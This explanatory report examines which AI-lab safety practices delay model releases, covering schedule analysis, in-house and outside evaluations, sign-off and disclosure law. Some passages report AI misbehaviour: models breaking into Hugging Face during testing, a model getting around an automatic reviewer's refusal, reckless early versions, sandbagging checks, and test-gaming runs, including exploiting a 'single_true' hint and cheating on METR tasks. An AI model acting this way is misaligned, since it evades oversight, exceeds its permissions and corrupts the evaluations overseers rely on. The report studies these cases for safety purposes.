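# Which safety practices lengthen the time to deployment at AI labs

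## How a model gets from training to release, and what counts as delay

AI labs that build the most capable models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, test a new model for dangerous abilities, attack it to find weaknesses, and build safeguards around it before the public can use it. Some of this work postpones the release, but some runs while the lab is still training the model or building the product, and doesn't change the release date. How long a safety practice takes is therefore a poor guide to how much delay it causes. A two-day check that holds up the release can cause more delay than a six-week study done during training. Identifying which practices cause delay requires a definition of delay and an understanding of the order of the steps between training and release.

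### The steps

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, the lab adjusts the weights until the network predicts text well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 lists the data for this stage as public internet pages, public and private datasets, and data generated by other models. (A system card is a lab's report on a model's tests and safeguards at release.) Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant that behaves as the lab wants. During training, the lab saves copies of the weights, known as checkpoints or snapshots, and eventually chooses a release candidate, the checkpoint it intends to release. If a candidate has a serious defect, the lab returns to post-training to produce another.

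The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes two stages of testing in its report on third-party assessments. Assessors first establish whether the model has crossed a threshold of dangerous ability, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon. If it has, the lab applies safeguards, and assessors then judge whether those work and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The second stage cannot finish before the safeguards exist, and the lab does not know for certain which safeguards it needs until the first stage is over. Labs can reduce this dependency by putting safeguards in place in advance that should suffice whatever the tests find, and the Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* reports that some do.

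Meanwhile, engineers prepare the servers, the apps and the interface for outside developers. This work can overlap with safety work. For example, Fable 5 has misuse classifiers, which are separate models that screen for harmful use. When one triggers in Anthropic's apps, the request goes to an older Claude model and the user gets a notice. In the main developer interface, the system blocks the request by default and returns a reason. Anthropic had to build both behaviors before launch, and that work could count as either release preparation or safety work.

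The last step is sign-off. Developers typically name people with the authority to approve or block a release and, according to the Forum, often keep them separate from the teams that ran the tests. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision on how a new model changes the company's published risk analysis.

### Three things that "deployment" can mean

A lab may use a model long before sign-off. Anthropic's card mentions "extensive internal use during the pre-release period" of Mythos 5. Use by the lab's own staff and systems is internal deployment. A limited release gives access to chosen outsiders, and a general release opens the model to any customer or member of the public. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights, but Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to vetted partners, with some safeguards lifted, and released Fable 5 generally, with additional classifiers.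 One set of weights can therefore have three deployment dates, and a practice may change only one of them. For example, classifiers that only the public version needs can delay the general release without delaying the partners' access.

"Pre-deployment testing" usually means testing before the last of the three. The nonprofit evaluator METR makes this point in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) and traces the habit to products such as cars and toys, where the main risk is to the consumer. An AI model can do harm earlier if thieves steal its weights or if it acts in ways nobody intended while still inside the lab. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, on their own during safety testing, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). A test that only has to finish before general release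 doesn't protect against such an accident. Checks before internal use might, and the time they take delays the start of internal use. From here on, "release" without a qualifier means general release.

### Critical path and slack

Since the late 1950s, project planners have had a method for working out which tasks determine a project's finish date. *Best Practice 6*, a chapter of the scheduling guide published by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs, defines the critical path as the longest continuous sequence of activities in a schedule. This sequence determines the earliest date the project can finish. Slack, or total float, is the time a task can slip before the finish date moves.

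GAO gives the example of finishing the interior of a house. Workers lay flooring for 6 days, then install kitchen cabinets for 2 and plumbing fixtures for 3, for a total of 11 days. The laundry-room cabinets take 1 day and can be installed at the same time as the kitchen cabinets, so they have one day of slack, meaning they can run a day late without delaying the finish. A one-day delay to the kitchen cabinets would delay the finish by a day. But dropping them altogether would save only one day, not two, because the plumber would still have to wait for the laundry-room cabinets.

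The same reasoning gives a definition of delay for an AI release. Let T be the earliest release date. Each chain of required tasks has a length, which is the sum of its tasks' durations and any compulsory waits between them, and the longest chain decides:

T = max(length of chain 1, length of chain 2, …)

The added delay of a practice *i* is the difference it makes to that maximum, all else equal:

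added delay of *i* = T(all tasks) − T(all tasks without *i*)

An activity's importance does not determine whether it is on the critical path. GAO warns managers that important or long activities may well be off the path, and that mundane ones such as staff training can be on it.

### An invented example

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a lab picks its release candidate on day 0 and three chains of work start at once. Product work takes 12 days. In-house tests and sign-off take 7. An outside evaluator's tests, with the lab's replies to them, take 24. The lab releases on day 24, when the last chain finishes. Without the outside evaluator it could have released on day 12, so 24 days of external testing add 12 days of delay. The in-house tests add none, because they have 17 days of slack.

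If the evaluator instead begins 14 days earlier, on a snapshot from late in post-training, the same 24 days of work end on day 10. That is two days before the product is ready, so the evaluation adds no delay.

| Invented case | External work ends | Release | Delay that external testing adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No external testing | – | day 12 | – |
| Testing starts on the release candidate | day 24 | day 24 | 12 days |
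| Testing starts 14 days earlier on a snapshot | day 10 | day 12 | none |
| Early start, but a finding needs 30 days of repair | day 40 | day 40 | 28 days |

The zero in the third row could easily change, because external testing has only two days of slack there. GAO notes that the critical path shifts as tasks run early or late. If the engineers cut product work from 12 days to 8, release moves up only to day 10, and the external tests add 2 days even though they take no longer than before.

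The formula can also understate the combined delay from practices that run at the same time. Suppose that external testing again starts on day 0 and that building safeguards also takes 24 days from the release candidate. Release falls on day 24. Removing either practice alone leaves the release on day 24, so the formula gives each an added delay of zero. If the lab dropped both, it could release on day 12. A lab could therefore truthfully say of each practice that it added no time, even though the two together added 12 days.

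Tasks that follow one another produce the reverse error. Suppose the evaluator's 24 days consist of 12 days of testing followed by 12 days of replies, with 12 days of product work alongside and no long safeguards chain. Removing either the testing or the replies brings release back to day 12, so each seems to add 12 days. Removing both also saves only 12 days, because the product work still takes that long. Estimates for single practices therefore cannot be added together, and an estimate for one practice means little without a list of the others that stay in place.

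### What to establish about each practice

How early a safety check can start depends on whether it needs the release candidate. A review of test designs needs mainly documents, and the Frontier Model Forum's report on outside assessments describes it as most valuable early, while the lab can still change the designs. Outside teams who bring their own methods learn most from a model close to the one the public will get, and people who attack the safeguards need representative ones. Anthropic similarly divided its biological and chemical tests for Mythos 5 between two versions of the model. It ran the trials with human experts on an earlier version without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, and it ran the automated tests for help with novel weapons on the final model.

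Testing a model earlier in training gives weaker evidence about the version that is released. The Forum's report on capability assessments calls it challenging to extrapolate from early training snapshots to final abilities, and a benchmark may not be very informative before a model is fine-tuned. Anthropic wrote that it had not directly compared the earlier version with the final one, though it expected the abilities that matter for risk to be broadly similar. That expectation is reasonable late in training but weaker for earlier snapshots. A lab that saves two weeks by testing a snapshot is less certain about the model it ships, unless it repeats the most informative tests on the release candidate.

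A test result is a release condition if release waits for it. Many test results are not release conditions. The Forum describes developers who continue detailed assessments while trusted partners or small groups of users already have access, and this work can run for months without changing the date of that first access. Documents are often vague about whether release waits for a result. For example, Anthropic says that outside evaluators' findings contribute to its launch decisions, which leaves open whether a launch would wait for a late report.

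A safety test delays release only if it outlasts the other work still running. According to the Forum, mostly automated comparisons with earlier models take days. Closer study of a model near a threshold of concern takes from a few days to a couple of weeks after the assessors receive the candidate for testing. If product work took 12 days, most of that testing time would add no delay, but if the product were ready on day 3, most of it would. The same test can therefore delay release at one company and not at another, depending as much on how quickly the engineers finish as on how quickly the testers do.

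A test delays release when release depends on its result and the result arrives after everything else is done. Starting the test on an early snapshot of the model makes delay less likely, but a long enough test will still finish last.

### Fixed delay and delay that depends on a finding

Some delay is fixed, meaning that a practice causes it every time. The clearest example is a waiting period, a minimum time that a rule imposes regardless of test results. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports a 14-day waiting period at Anthropic between the arrival of a new model and its use to improve future ones. That rule affects internal deployment. A test also causes fixed delay if it always finishes after the product work.

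Other delays occur only when a test finds a problem. In the example with the early start, external testing ends on day 10. If there is a 20% chance that it finds a problem that takes 30 days to repair, four releases out of five come out on day 12 as planned, and the fifth comes out on day 40, which is 28 days late. The expected delay is 0.2 × 28 = 5.6 days, although no single release is delayed by that amount. A lab planning a launch cares about the 28 days, while someone comparing policies over many releases may care more about the 5.6. The delay would be longer if the repaired model had to be tested again.

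Starting early helps even here. If the same evaluator had begun on day 0, testing would have ended on day 24 and the repair on day 54, and the expected delay would have been 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 42 = 18 days. Most of the difference comes from the uneventful releases. In the bad case, the early start saves 14 of the 42 days and leaves a month-long hold (a postponement because a test gave a bad or uncertain result).

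Risk of this sort is easy to miss on a chart that marks only the longest chain. *Schedule Risk Analysis Simplified*, from the Project Management Institute, advises planners to track the shorter chains too, because they may carry more risk than the longest one. The external tests that end on day 10 are one of these shorter chains.

The more results a release requires, the more likely it is to be late. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* gives the arithmetic for a point in a schedule where several chains of tasks meet and the latest one sets the date. If two chains each have a 60% chance of finishing on time, the chance that both do is only 36%, and a third such chain lowers it to 22%. A model's release is a point of this kind. If it has five conditions, each 90% likely to be met on time, the chance of meeting the planned date is 59%. This assumes that delays are independent, which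 is doubtful in an AI lab, where one bad checkpoint can disrupt several tests at once. When delays cluster in this way, the chance is higher than 59%, but each additional condition with some risk of its own still lowers it.

### One model's delay and the pace of models

Delaying each model does not necessarily make releases less frequent. If a lab finishes a model every 21 days and testing holds each one back by 12 days, releases still come 21 days apart. Users get each model 12 days later, but the delay does not grow from one model to the next.

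Releases become less frequent when successive models need the same scarce resource, such as an outside testing team. Suppose the team needs 24 days per model and can test only one at a time, while a new model is ready every 21 days. The second model waits 3 days for its tests to begin, and the tenth waits 27. If the lab can't release a model until its tests are finished, it will eventually release one every 24 days, no matter how much faster it trains them.

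The intervals in that example are close to real ones. Anthropic published its card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 is dated June 30, 21 days later, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is dated July 24, another 24 days later. Axios reported that month that the speed of development and the rapidly rising cost of computing power were putting pressure on the people who evaluate such models. However, the three releases did not all need equal scrutiny. Anthropic described Sonnet 5 as no advance on its most capable models and Opus 5 as no more capable overall than Fable 5, and the Frontier Model Forum says quick automated comparisons are often enough for models behind the frontier. A queue is more likely when several models in a row advance the frontier.

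AI development can also be slowed on purpose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued for slower growth in capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Testing one model for longer would not slow that growth if the lab kept training the next one in the meantime.

### What the public record leaves out

Measuring a delay requires knowing when the model would otherwise have been released. GAO's *Ten Best Practices* asks programs to keep a baseline schedule, a fixed target that managers can measure slippage against. AI labs presumably keep something similar internally, but they rarely publish planned release dates. Outsiders can see when a model came out and sometimes which days an evaluator had access, but almost never when the product was ready.

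*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list the blogger miclchen compiled with the help of an AI model, cautions that many labs don't disclose how long outside tests lasted, and that access seven days before launch does not imply seven days of testing. It can also be unclear whether testing delayed a release. If an evaluator finished the day before release, the lab may have waited for the results, or it may have fixed the launch date first and given the evaluator whatever days were left, in which case the test caused no delay.

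Added delay usually has to be inferred, and stated release conditions and remarks about haste help. Anthropic wrote that it had prioritized the robustness and coverage of Fable 5's new classifiers "in order to launch Fable more quickly", and that it would improve their precision afterward. A lab has little reason to make that tradeoff on a task with plenty of slack, so the classifiers were probably on or near the critical path. The number of days saved cannot be determined from the remark.

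In one recent case, both the planned date and the revised date are public. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, Anthropic's chief executive announced that pre-training of the company's next model would start in January 2027 instead of November, a postponement of at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that no particular incident prompted the postponement and that Anthropic means to use the time to improve security and alignment. Both dates are for the start of training, many steps before release. How much later the model reaches the public depends on how much of the time Anthropic makes up, and the company has given neither an original nor a revised release date to compare.

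## The lab's own evaluations, reports and sign-off

A lab's own staff run most of the tests reported in a system card, and they can begin long before outsiders have access to the model. The delay this work adds to a release depends on how much of it needs the finished model and how much must be done by people, since a lab can't speed up human work by adding computers.

### What labs test in-house

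Labs test mainly for four things. Biological tests measure whether a model could help someone make a weapon. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 with the most capable model it had broadly released. The card includes results on questions about why a laboratory procedure failed, and compares the model's scores with those of scientists. In cyber tests, a model tries to find and exploit software flaws. Tests of AI research ability assess whether a model could speed up AI development. In one of them, Astra had to diagnose 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix, and it solved 78%. Alignment tests examine how a model behaves, including whether it deceives users or works around a restriction.

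All four draw on the same few kinds of work, which differ in what has to exist before they can start.

| Work | What it needs first | Can it overlap training? |
|---|---|---|
| Building tests and measuring how well human experts do on them | Nothing from the new model | Yes |
| Automated runs | A snapshot, and later the release candidate | Yes, except the final runs |
| Trials with human participants, expert grading | A capable snapshot and weeks or days of people's time | Only if the lab accepts an earlier snapshot |
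| Staff surveys and reports from pilot use | A version that staff can use in their daily work | Partly |
| Written risk judgment and sign-off | The results | Drafting can, the decision can't |

### Building and running the tests

Much of the slow work in building a test is done only once. OpenAI compares its models' virology scores with those of 36 experts recruited by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. For two other biology tests, OpenAI recruited 19 and 12 scientists with doctorates. It reuses these human scores for every later model. OpenAI had also started work on replacements for two aging biology tests before it began testing Astra.

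OpenAI built two of Astra's alignment tests after the model had finished training. One of them measures what a model does when an automatic reviewer has just refused to let it run a command. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs at its highest effort setting, and Astra never did. A late test has the scientific advantage that the model can't have trained on it, but the work of building it falls in the weeks when delay is most likely. Another of Astra's tests, which checks whether a model attacks systems outside its assigned task, dates from after the July break-in at Hugging Face, so OpenAI had at most about two months to build it, run it and interpret the results.

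Automated runs are fast because a lab can do many at once. One of OpenAI's research tests has 12 tasks, each with a single processor and a limit of five hours. Running them all at once on 12 processors takes up to five hours, instead of up to 60 one after another. Even the long cyber runs on Astra took hours rather than weeks. The model produced a working attack on a widely used web browser in 29 hours, with experts present only to supervise and check. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack. The browser test took 41 hours of running time in total, plus the experts' time for setup and checking. Astra also compromised an operating system within 12 hours.

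### Work that needs people

Trials with people take longer. An uplift trial measures how much a model's help improves people's performance at a dangerous task. Anthropic ran such trials for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released in April 2026 only to partners, for defensive cybersecurity. In one trial, biology PhD graduates constructed catastrophic scenarios, and Anthropic assessed whether their plans were feasible. Every plan had critical shortcomings. Specialists also probed the model directly for dangerous help. Anthropic ran both the trials and the probing on an earlier snapshot of the model, citing their "longer time requirement". This is fairly direct evidence that waiting to run them on the final version could have delayed the release.

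A lab can also avoid waiting for a slow study by assuming that its model is dangerous. OpenAI treated Astra as "High" in biological capability, a level at which its safety framework requires safeguards, while noting that further studies in real laboratories might change that conclusion. The release didn't have to wait for those studies because the safeguards were already in place. But legitimate researchers may face blocks that a completed study would have shown to be unnecessary.

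Labs can skip some tests on weaker models. OpenAI didn't run its tests for the most severe biological risks on GPT-6 Luna, a small model released later in September, because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all the easier ones. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, did not advance beyond its most capable model, so the company could rely on an earlier risk assessment for much of the argument.

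Evaluating the strongest models, though, increasingly requires human judgment. Many automated tests have become saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the test to show how capable they are. When Claude Opus 4.6 reached most of the thresholds on short research tasks, Anthropic turned to a survey of 16 employees. None thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher, although some thought it might with powerful enough supporting software. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic relied partly on trends across models, which it called very noisy, and on staff reports, which it called subjective.

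Staff can report on a model only after they have used it. An early version of Mythos Preview went into internal use on February 24, after a 24-hour alignment review, and Anthropic published the system card six weeks later, on April 7. That was enough time for plenty of pilot use, but the dates don't show which task determined the release date. If models keep saturating automated tests, labs will have to build harder ones in time or replace them with slower evidence such as staff reports.

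### Testing a snapshot instead of the release candidate

Testing during training is now common policy. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls for detecting dangerous levels of capability throughout a model's life cycle. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several snapshots with normal safety training, several "helpful-only" versions without the training that makes a model refuse, and the final release candidate. Some snapshots did better on biology and others on cyber or autonomy. Anthropic counted the highest score any version achieved, so that a weak result from one couldn't hide an ability another had shown.

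Taking the highest score protects against some errors, but it can't reveal an ability that appears late in training and that only a human trial would detect. A lab that ran its human trials on an earlier snapshot therefore has to repeat them on the final model or argue that the two versions are close enough.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran the same automated tests on the earlier snapshot and on later ones, and found comparable scores. It inferred that repeating the human trials on the later snapshots would also have given much the same results. This was better support than it had two months later for Mythos 5, when it had made no direct comparison. Relying on this inference saves a lot of time, because only the automated tests have to wait for the release candidate.

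The argument's weak point is saturation. When two versions of a model both score near the maximum on an automated test, the test can't show whether one would help a skilled person more than the other. Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview had saturated many of its most objective tests. The comparison is therefore least informative for the most capable models, where a mistake would matter most. Repeating the human trial on the release candidate with fewer participants would be a partial remedy, and it would take less time than a full trial.

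A model's behavior carries over from one snapshot to another less reliably than its abilities do, because later training often aims to change behavior. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview describes reckless actions by early internal versions and labels them as such, but its evaluations use the final snapshot unless it states otherwise. Some checks pool several versions. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a check for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) in which Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts from a mixture that included two partly trained snapshots and the final one. A pooled sample can show whether the problem arose anywhere in training, but it gives less evidence about the released model than 1,000 transcripts from that model alone.

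The release candidate isn't always the best version to test, because it refuses to answer some questions. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, Astra scored 63% when refusals counted as wrong answers and 90% when they counted as right ones. OpenAI treats 80% as a warning level, so whether Astra reached it on that test depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. A helpful-only version avoids this problem, and a lab can make one from a snapshot before the release candidate exists. OpenAI used such a version of Astra for some of its tests of the most severe biological risks.

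Early runs also expose faulty tests while there is still time to fix or replace them. In one biology test, OpenAI gave its models five candidate proteins without telling them that only one would bind to the target. Its staff read the transcripts and found that some unfinished versions of a model had worked this out from a computer setting whose name included "single_true". OpenAI decided to retire the test, partly for that reason. If it had found the fault only in the final run, it would have had to either repair the test late or accept a result it couldn't trust.

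### OpenAI's shorter testing periods

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had drastically cut its testing time. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* says that GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months of testing, while testers of the reasoning model o3 had days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds that they sometimes had less than a week. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, a person familiar with GPT-4's testing said that it revealed dangerous capabilities only after two months.

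OpenAI may have needed much of the six months for the product anyway, so the finding after two months is stronger evidence than the six months. A test period of a few days would probably have missed it, at least for a model as unfamiliar as GPT-4 was then. Later testers have an easier task in one respect, because they know which dangers to look for and have tests ready.

OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, told the newspaper that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation does shorten the tests a lab already has. It helps less in situations like the GPT-4 case, in which people needed time to find something they hadn't anticipated. By 2026, however, automated work could also find unexpected problems, as Astra did when it discovered new browser flaws unaided.

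Windows Central also cites a separate 2024 report that OpenAI sent out invitations to the GPT-4o launch party before its safety team ran the tests. "We basically failed at the process," a source said. If the account is right, OpenAI set the launch date before testing, and the tests could have delayed deployment only if a result had been bad enough to make the company postpone or cancel the launch.

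Two of the 2025 criticisms concerned which versions of its models OpenAI tested. A former technical employee said it was bad practice to test checkpoints that the company was still changing, and OpenAI answered that they were nearly identical to the final models. The other criticism was that OpenAI had fine-tuned only older, weaker models for its most demanding misuse tests. This fine-tuning is extra training on a dangerous subject, done to see how much a determined attacker could get out of the model. The Decoder noted that the o3-mini report gave a fine-tuning result only for GPT-4o.

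Later system cards partly address these criticisms. Labs now openly describe testing checkpoints, and Anthropic gives reasons for trusting the results. OpenAI's use of a helpful-only Astra removes the refusals that would hide an ability, but that isn't the same as giving the model extra training in virology. The time pressure seems to remain. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 has a section headed "On evaluation integrity under time pressure", and *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, points out that the model arrived only two months after Opus 4.5 and that Claude itself did most of the evaluating. At that pace, if testing one model took six months, three more would arrive by the time it finished.

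### Sign-off and the written report

After the last test results come in, the lab still has to report on them, review the report and make a decision. Three specialist teams at Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 and summarized their findings in a report, which a separate team then criticized. The company consulted outside experts on the final results, one of the specialist teams finished the report, and the separate team commented again. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive made the decision. At OpenAI, an internal report on safeguards informs a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, and the company's leadership decides. At Google DeepMind, a forum called Launch Review approves model releases, according to Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026).

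Each of these steps uses the output of the one before, so adding staff or computers saves very little time. Drafting early helps more, since authors can describe the methods and the snapshot results before the final numbers are ready. But a problem found late can force the lab to go back through the whole sequence. Anthropic disclosed that, late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview, it discovered oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities.

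The labs' public reports are long. *The Deferral Trap*, an essay on AI governance, gives the length of Mythos Preview's system card as 244 pages, and *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives 319 pages for those models' card, published two months later. Page counts are a poor measure of delay, because many people write in parallel and much of the text describes tests that recur from model to model. Corrections are a better sign of how close to the deadline the labs work. The day after publishing the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic removed a quotation that had come from a different model and corrected its account of an outside group's findings. OpenAI revised Astra's health scores 19 days after release because it had set up the tests wrongly. Anthropic lowered one of Opus 4.6's web-search scores from 86.81% to 86.57% after finding that the model had reached some answers in unintended ways. These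 changes were modest, and none appears to have affected a release decision, but they suggest that the labs didn't delay release to double-check every number.

Labs have also moved some writing away from the release date. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers all the company's models and safeguards together, and the company expects to publish a new one every three to six months, whether or not it is releasing a model. The system card then has to cover only what a new model changes. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.6, it promised that a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model would follow shortly. Anthropic did publish that report, but it did not wait for it before launching the model. For Mythos Preview, though, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) has the same date as the system card.

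### Cards that came after the model

In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing its main safety document, the model card, which is Google's equivalent of a system card. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported on April 9 that the card was still missing. A spokesperson had said a week earlier that Google had finished its tests before release and that the documents were "forthcoming". Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on April 16. A later version of the card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, labels the first version of the model "03-25", which suggests a gap of about 22 days. The April 16 card deferred the detailed technical report until after general availability and promised a separate report on dangerous capabilities "soon".

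Publication was therefore not a condition of release for that model. Testing may have been a condition, if Google's account is accurate, but for three weeks outsiders had no results to check that account against. OpenAI published no report for GPT-4.1, which it described as "not a frontier model", according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*. Google later changed its practice, and the blogger thezvi credits it with publishing the model card and safety results for Gemini 3 at the model's public release.

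Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, complained in 2025 that no law made companies tell the public what their models could do, City AM reported. California has since passed such a law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a company can no longer exempt a model by declaring it behind the frontier.

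A gap like the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro would now break the law for any model that meets the definition. Publication is now a condition of release, even a limited one, because the act counts giving a model to outsiders for their own use as deployment. Use by the lab's own staff doesn't count, so Mythos Preview's six weeks inside Anthropic required no public report. Large developers must send a state office summaries of their risk assessments for internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule, but no release has to wait for these summaries.

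The added delay is probably small for companies that already publish system cards with their models. The act requires summaries, which a lab could write in far fewer than 244 pages, and it sets no minimum testing period.

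## Testing by outside evaluators and governments

California's law requires large developers to report what part outside evaluators played in assessing a model, but it doesn't require them to invite any, and most leading labs do so voluntarily. The published dates show little sign that outside testing delays launches, though it seems more likely to do so than most safety checks, because evaluators usually receive a new model in the last weeks before release, when the schedule has little slack. In several cases, a lab released its model before an outside evaluator had finished.

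A major release now involves several outside groups. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, which came out in April 2026, covers tests by Irregular, which measures hacking ability; Apollo Research, which looks for deception; and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The groups can work at the same time, so their testing windows (the days between an evaluator's first access and its last day of testing) don't necessarily add up.

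### From contract to publication

An outside evaluation starts with a contract. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements. Its evaluators sign a nondisclosure agreement, and the outputs of an unreleased model count as confidential, so evaluators need written approval to publish anything based on them. OpenAI offers to pay evaluators regardless of their findings. METR takes no payment, though it accepts free use of the models. A lab and an evaluator can agree on these terms before a model exists and reuse them for the next model.

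Evaluators can also prepare the tests in advance. According to the UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), the institute's staff design, review and approve their experiments, and draft the report, before they receive a model.

The evaluator then needs access to the model and time to connect its own software. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, a second version without the usual safeguards, the model's unedited reasoning and a setup guide. Small technical differences can add time at this stage. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025, the interface lacked a setting that METR's software relied on, so each action used more text. METR compensated by giving the model a larger text allowance than it had given any earlier model.

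The next step is elicitation, which means trying to get a model's best performance with better prompts, tools or extra training. Without it, a model may score poorly only because the evaluator used it badly. METR tried two other software setups on Codex-Max, and both seemed to do worse than METR's own, but it couldn't complete a like-for-like comparison during the assessment.

The runs are mostly automatic, but staff do much of the analysis. An automatic monitor flagged 27 of 385 Codex-Max runs as possible cheating, and METR's staff read them and confirmed 14. METR's main result is the model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Counting the 14 runs as failures cut the estimate from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes.

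The same problem made METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol nearly useless. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust and relied partly on other test scores from OpenAI. More computing power would not have helped, because the difficulty was how to interpret the runs.

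The lab also has to answer a list of questions from METR, such as whether training gave the model a reason to hide its reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says OpenAI's answers about GPT-5 made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. Finally, the lab checks the draft report for errors and secrets before the evaluator publishes it.

| Step | Does it need the new model? |
|---|---|
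| Contract and publication terms | No |
| Designing tests, drafting the report | No |
| Access and technical setup | Yes, but an early checkpoint is enough for most of it |
| Elicitation | Yes |
| Runs | Yes, and the last ones need the release candidate |
| Analysis | No, unless the evaluator has to repeat runs |
| The lab's answers to questions | No, but the lab must know how it trained the model |
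| The lab's review of the draft, publication | No |

METR published the dates of its work on Codex-Max. It received an early checkpoint on November 4, sent its questions on November 5 and received a second checkpoint on November 7. OpenAI answered the most important questions on November 10 and confirmed on November 11 that the second checkpoint was final. On November 12, it told METR that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14. OpenAI announced the release on November 19 in *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025).

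METR calls this a two-week evaluation, but all the results in its report date from after the bug warning, except those it labels as coming from an early checkpoint. The runs behind the later results therefore began at most two days before the draft and at most a week before release. In the earlier days, METR's staff found seven faulty tasks by reading an earlier checkpoint's failed runs, which let them check how much those tasks affected the final score.

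### How long outside evaluators have had

The table shows testing windows that a lab or an evaluator has disclosed. Most of the figures come from system cards and evaluators' reports, as quoted by miclchen.

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Testing window | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (history) | Sept. 12, 2024 | METR | 6 days, Sept. 3–9 | METR |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint | OpenAI |
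| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks | OpenAI; METR |
| GPT-5 | Aug. 7, 2025 | METR | three weeks, with access from July 10 | METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sept. 29, 2025 | UK institute | access from Sept. 22, to an early snapshot | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Nov. 19, 2025 | METR | two weeks, with access from Nov. 4 | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov. 24, 2025 | UK institute | 8 days from Nov. 13 | Anthropic |
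| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov. 24, 2025 | CAISI | one week | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb. 5, 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb. 5, 2026 | CAISI | one week | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, April 2–9 | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | METR | length not stated | METR |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | by September 2026 | UK institute | no access before release | eWeek |

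The two figures for o3 may describe the same period, since three weeks contain 15 working days. For GPT-5, METR had access to the model for four weeks before release but tested it for three.

Testing windows haven't lengthened as models have become more capable. GPT-5's is the longest in the table, and six months later the UK institute had three working days to test Opus 4.6. Some labs report longer windows. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, asked them for the longest continuous access they had given any outsider before release. OpenAI reported two to three weeks for GPT-5, Google DeepMind reported three to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI reported more than five weeks for Grok 4. Neither Google DeepMind nor xAI named its evaluators, so outsiders can't ask the evaluators how they spent the time.

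Published lengths of outside tests are rarer for models released since mid-2026, although the testing continues. METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, and Futurum's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* describes findings on Astra from the UK institute and Apollo. Few dates are public, partly because of secrecy. METR (2026) puts evaluation timelines for unreleased models among its most restricted information. Only the researchers directly involved may see this information, and they use code names when discussing it.

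### Why a window is not a delay

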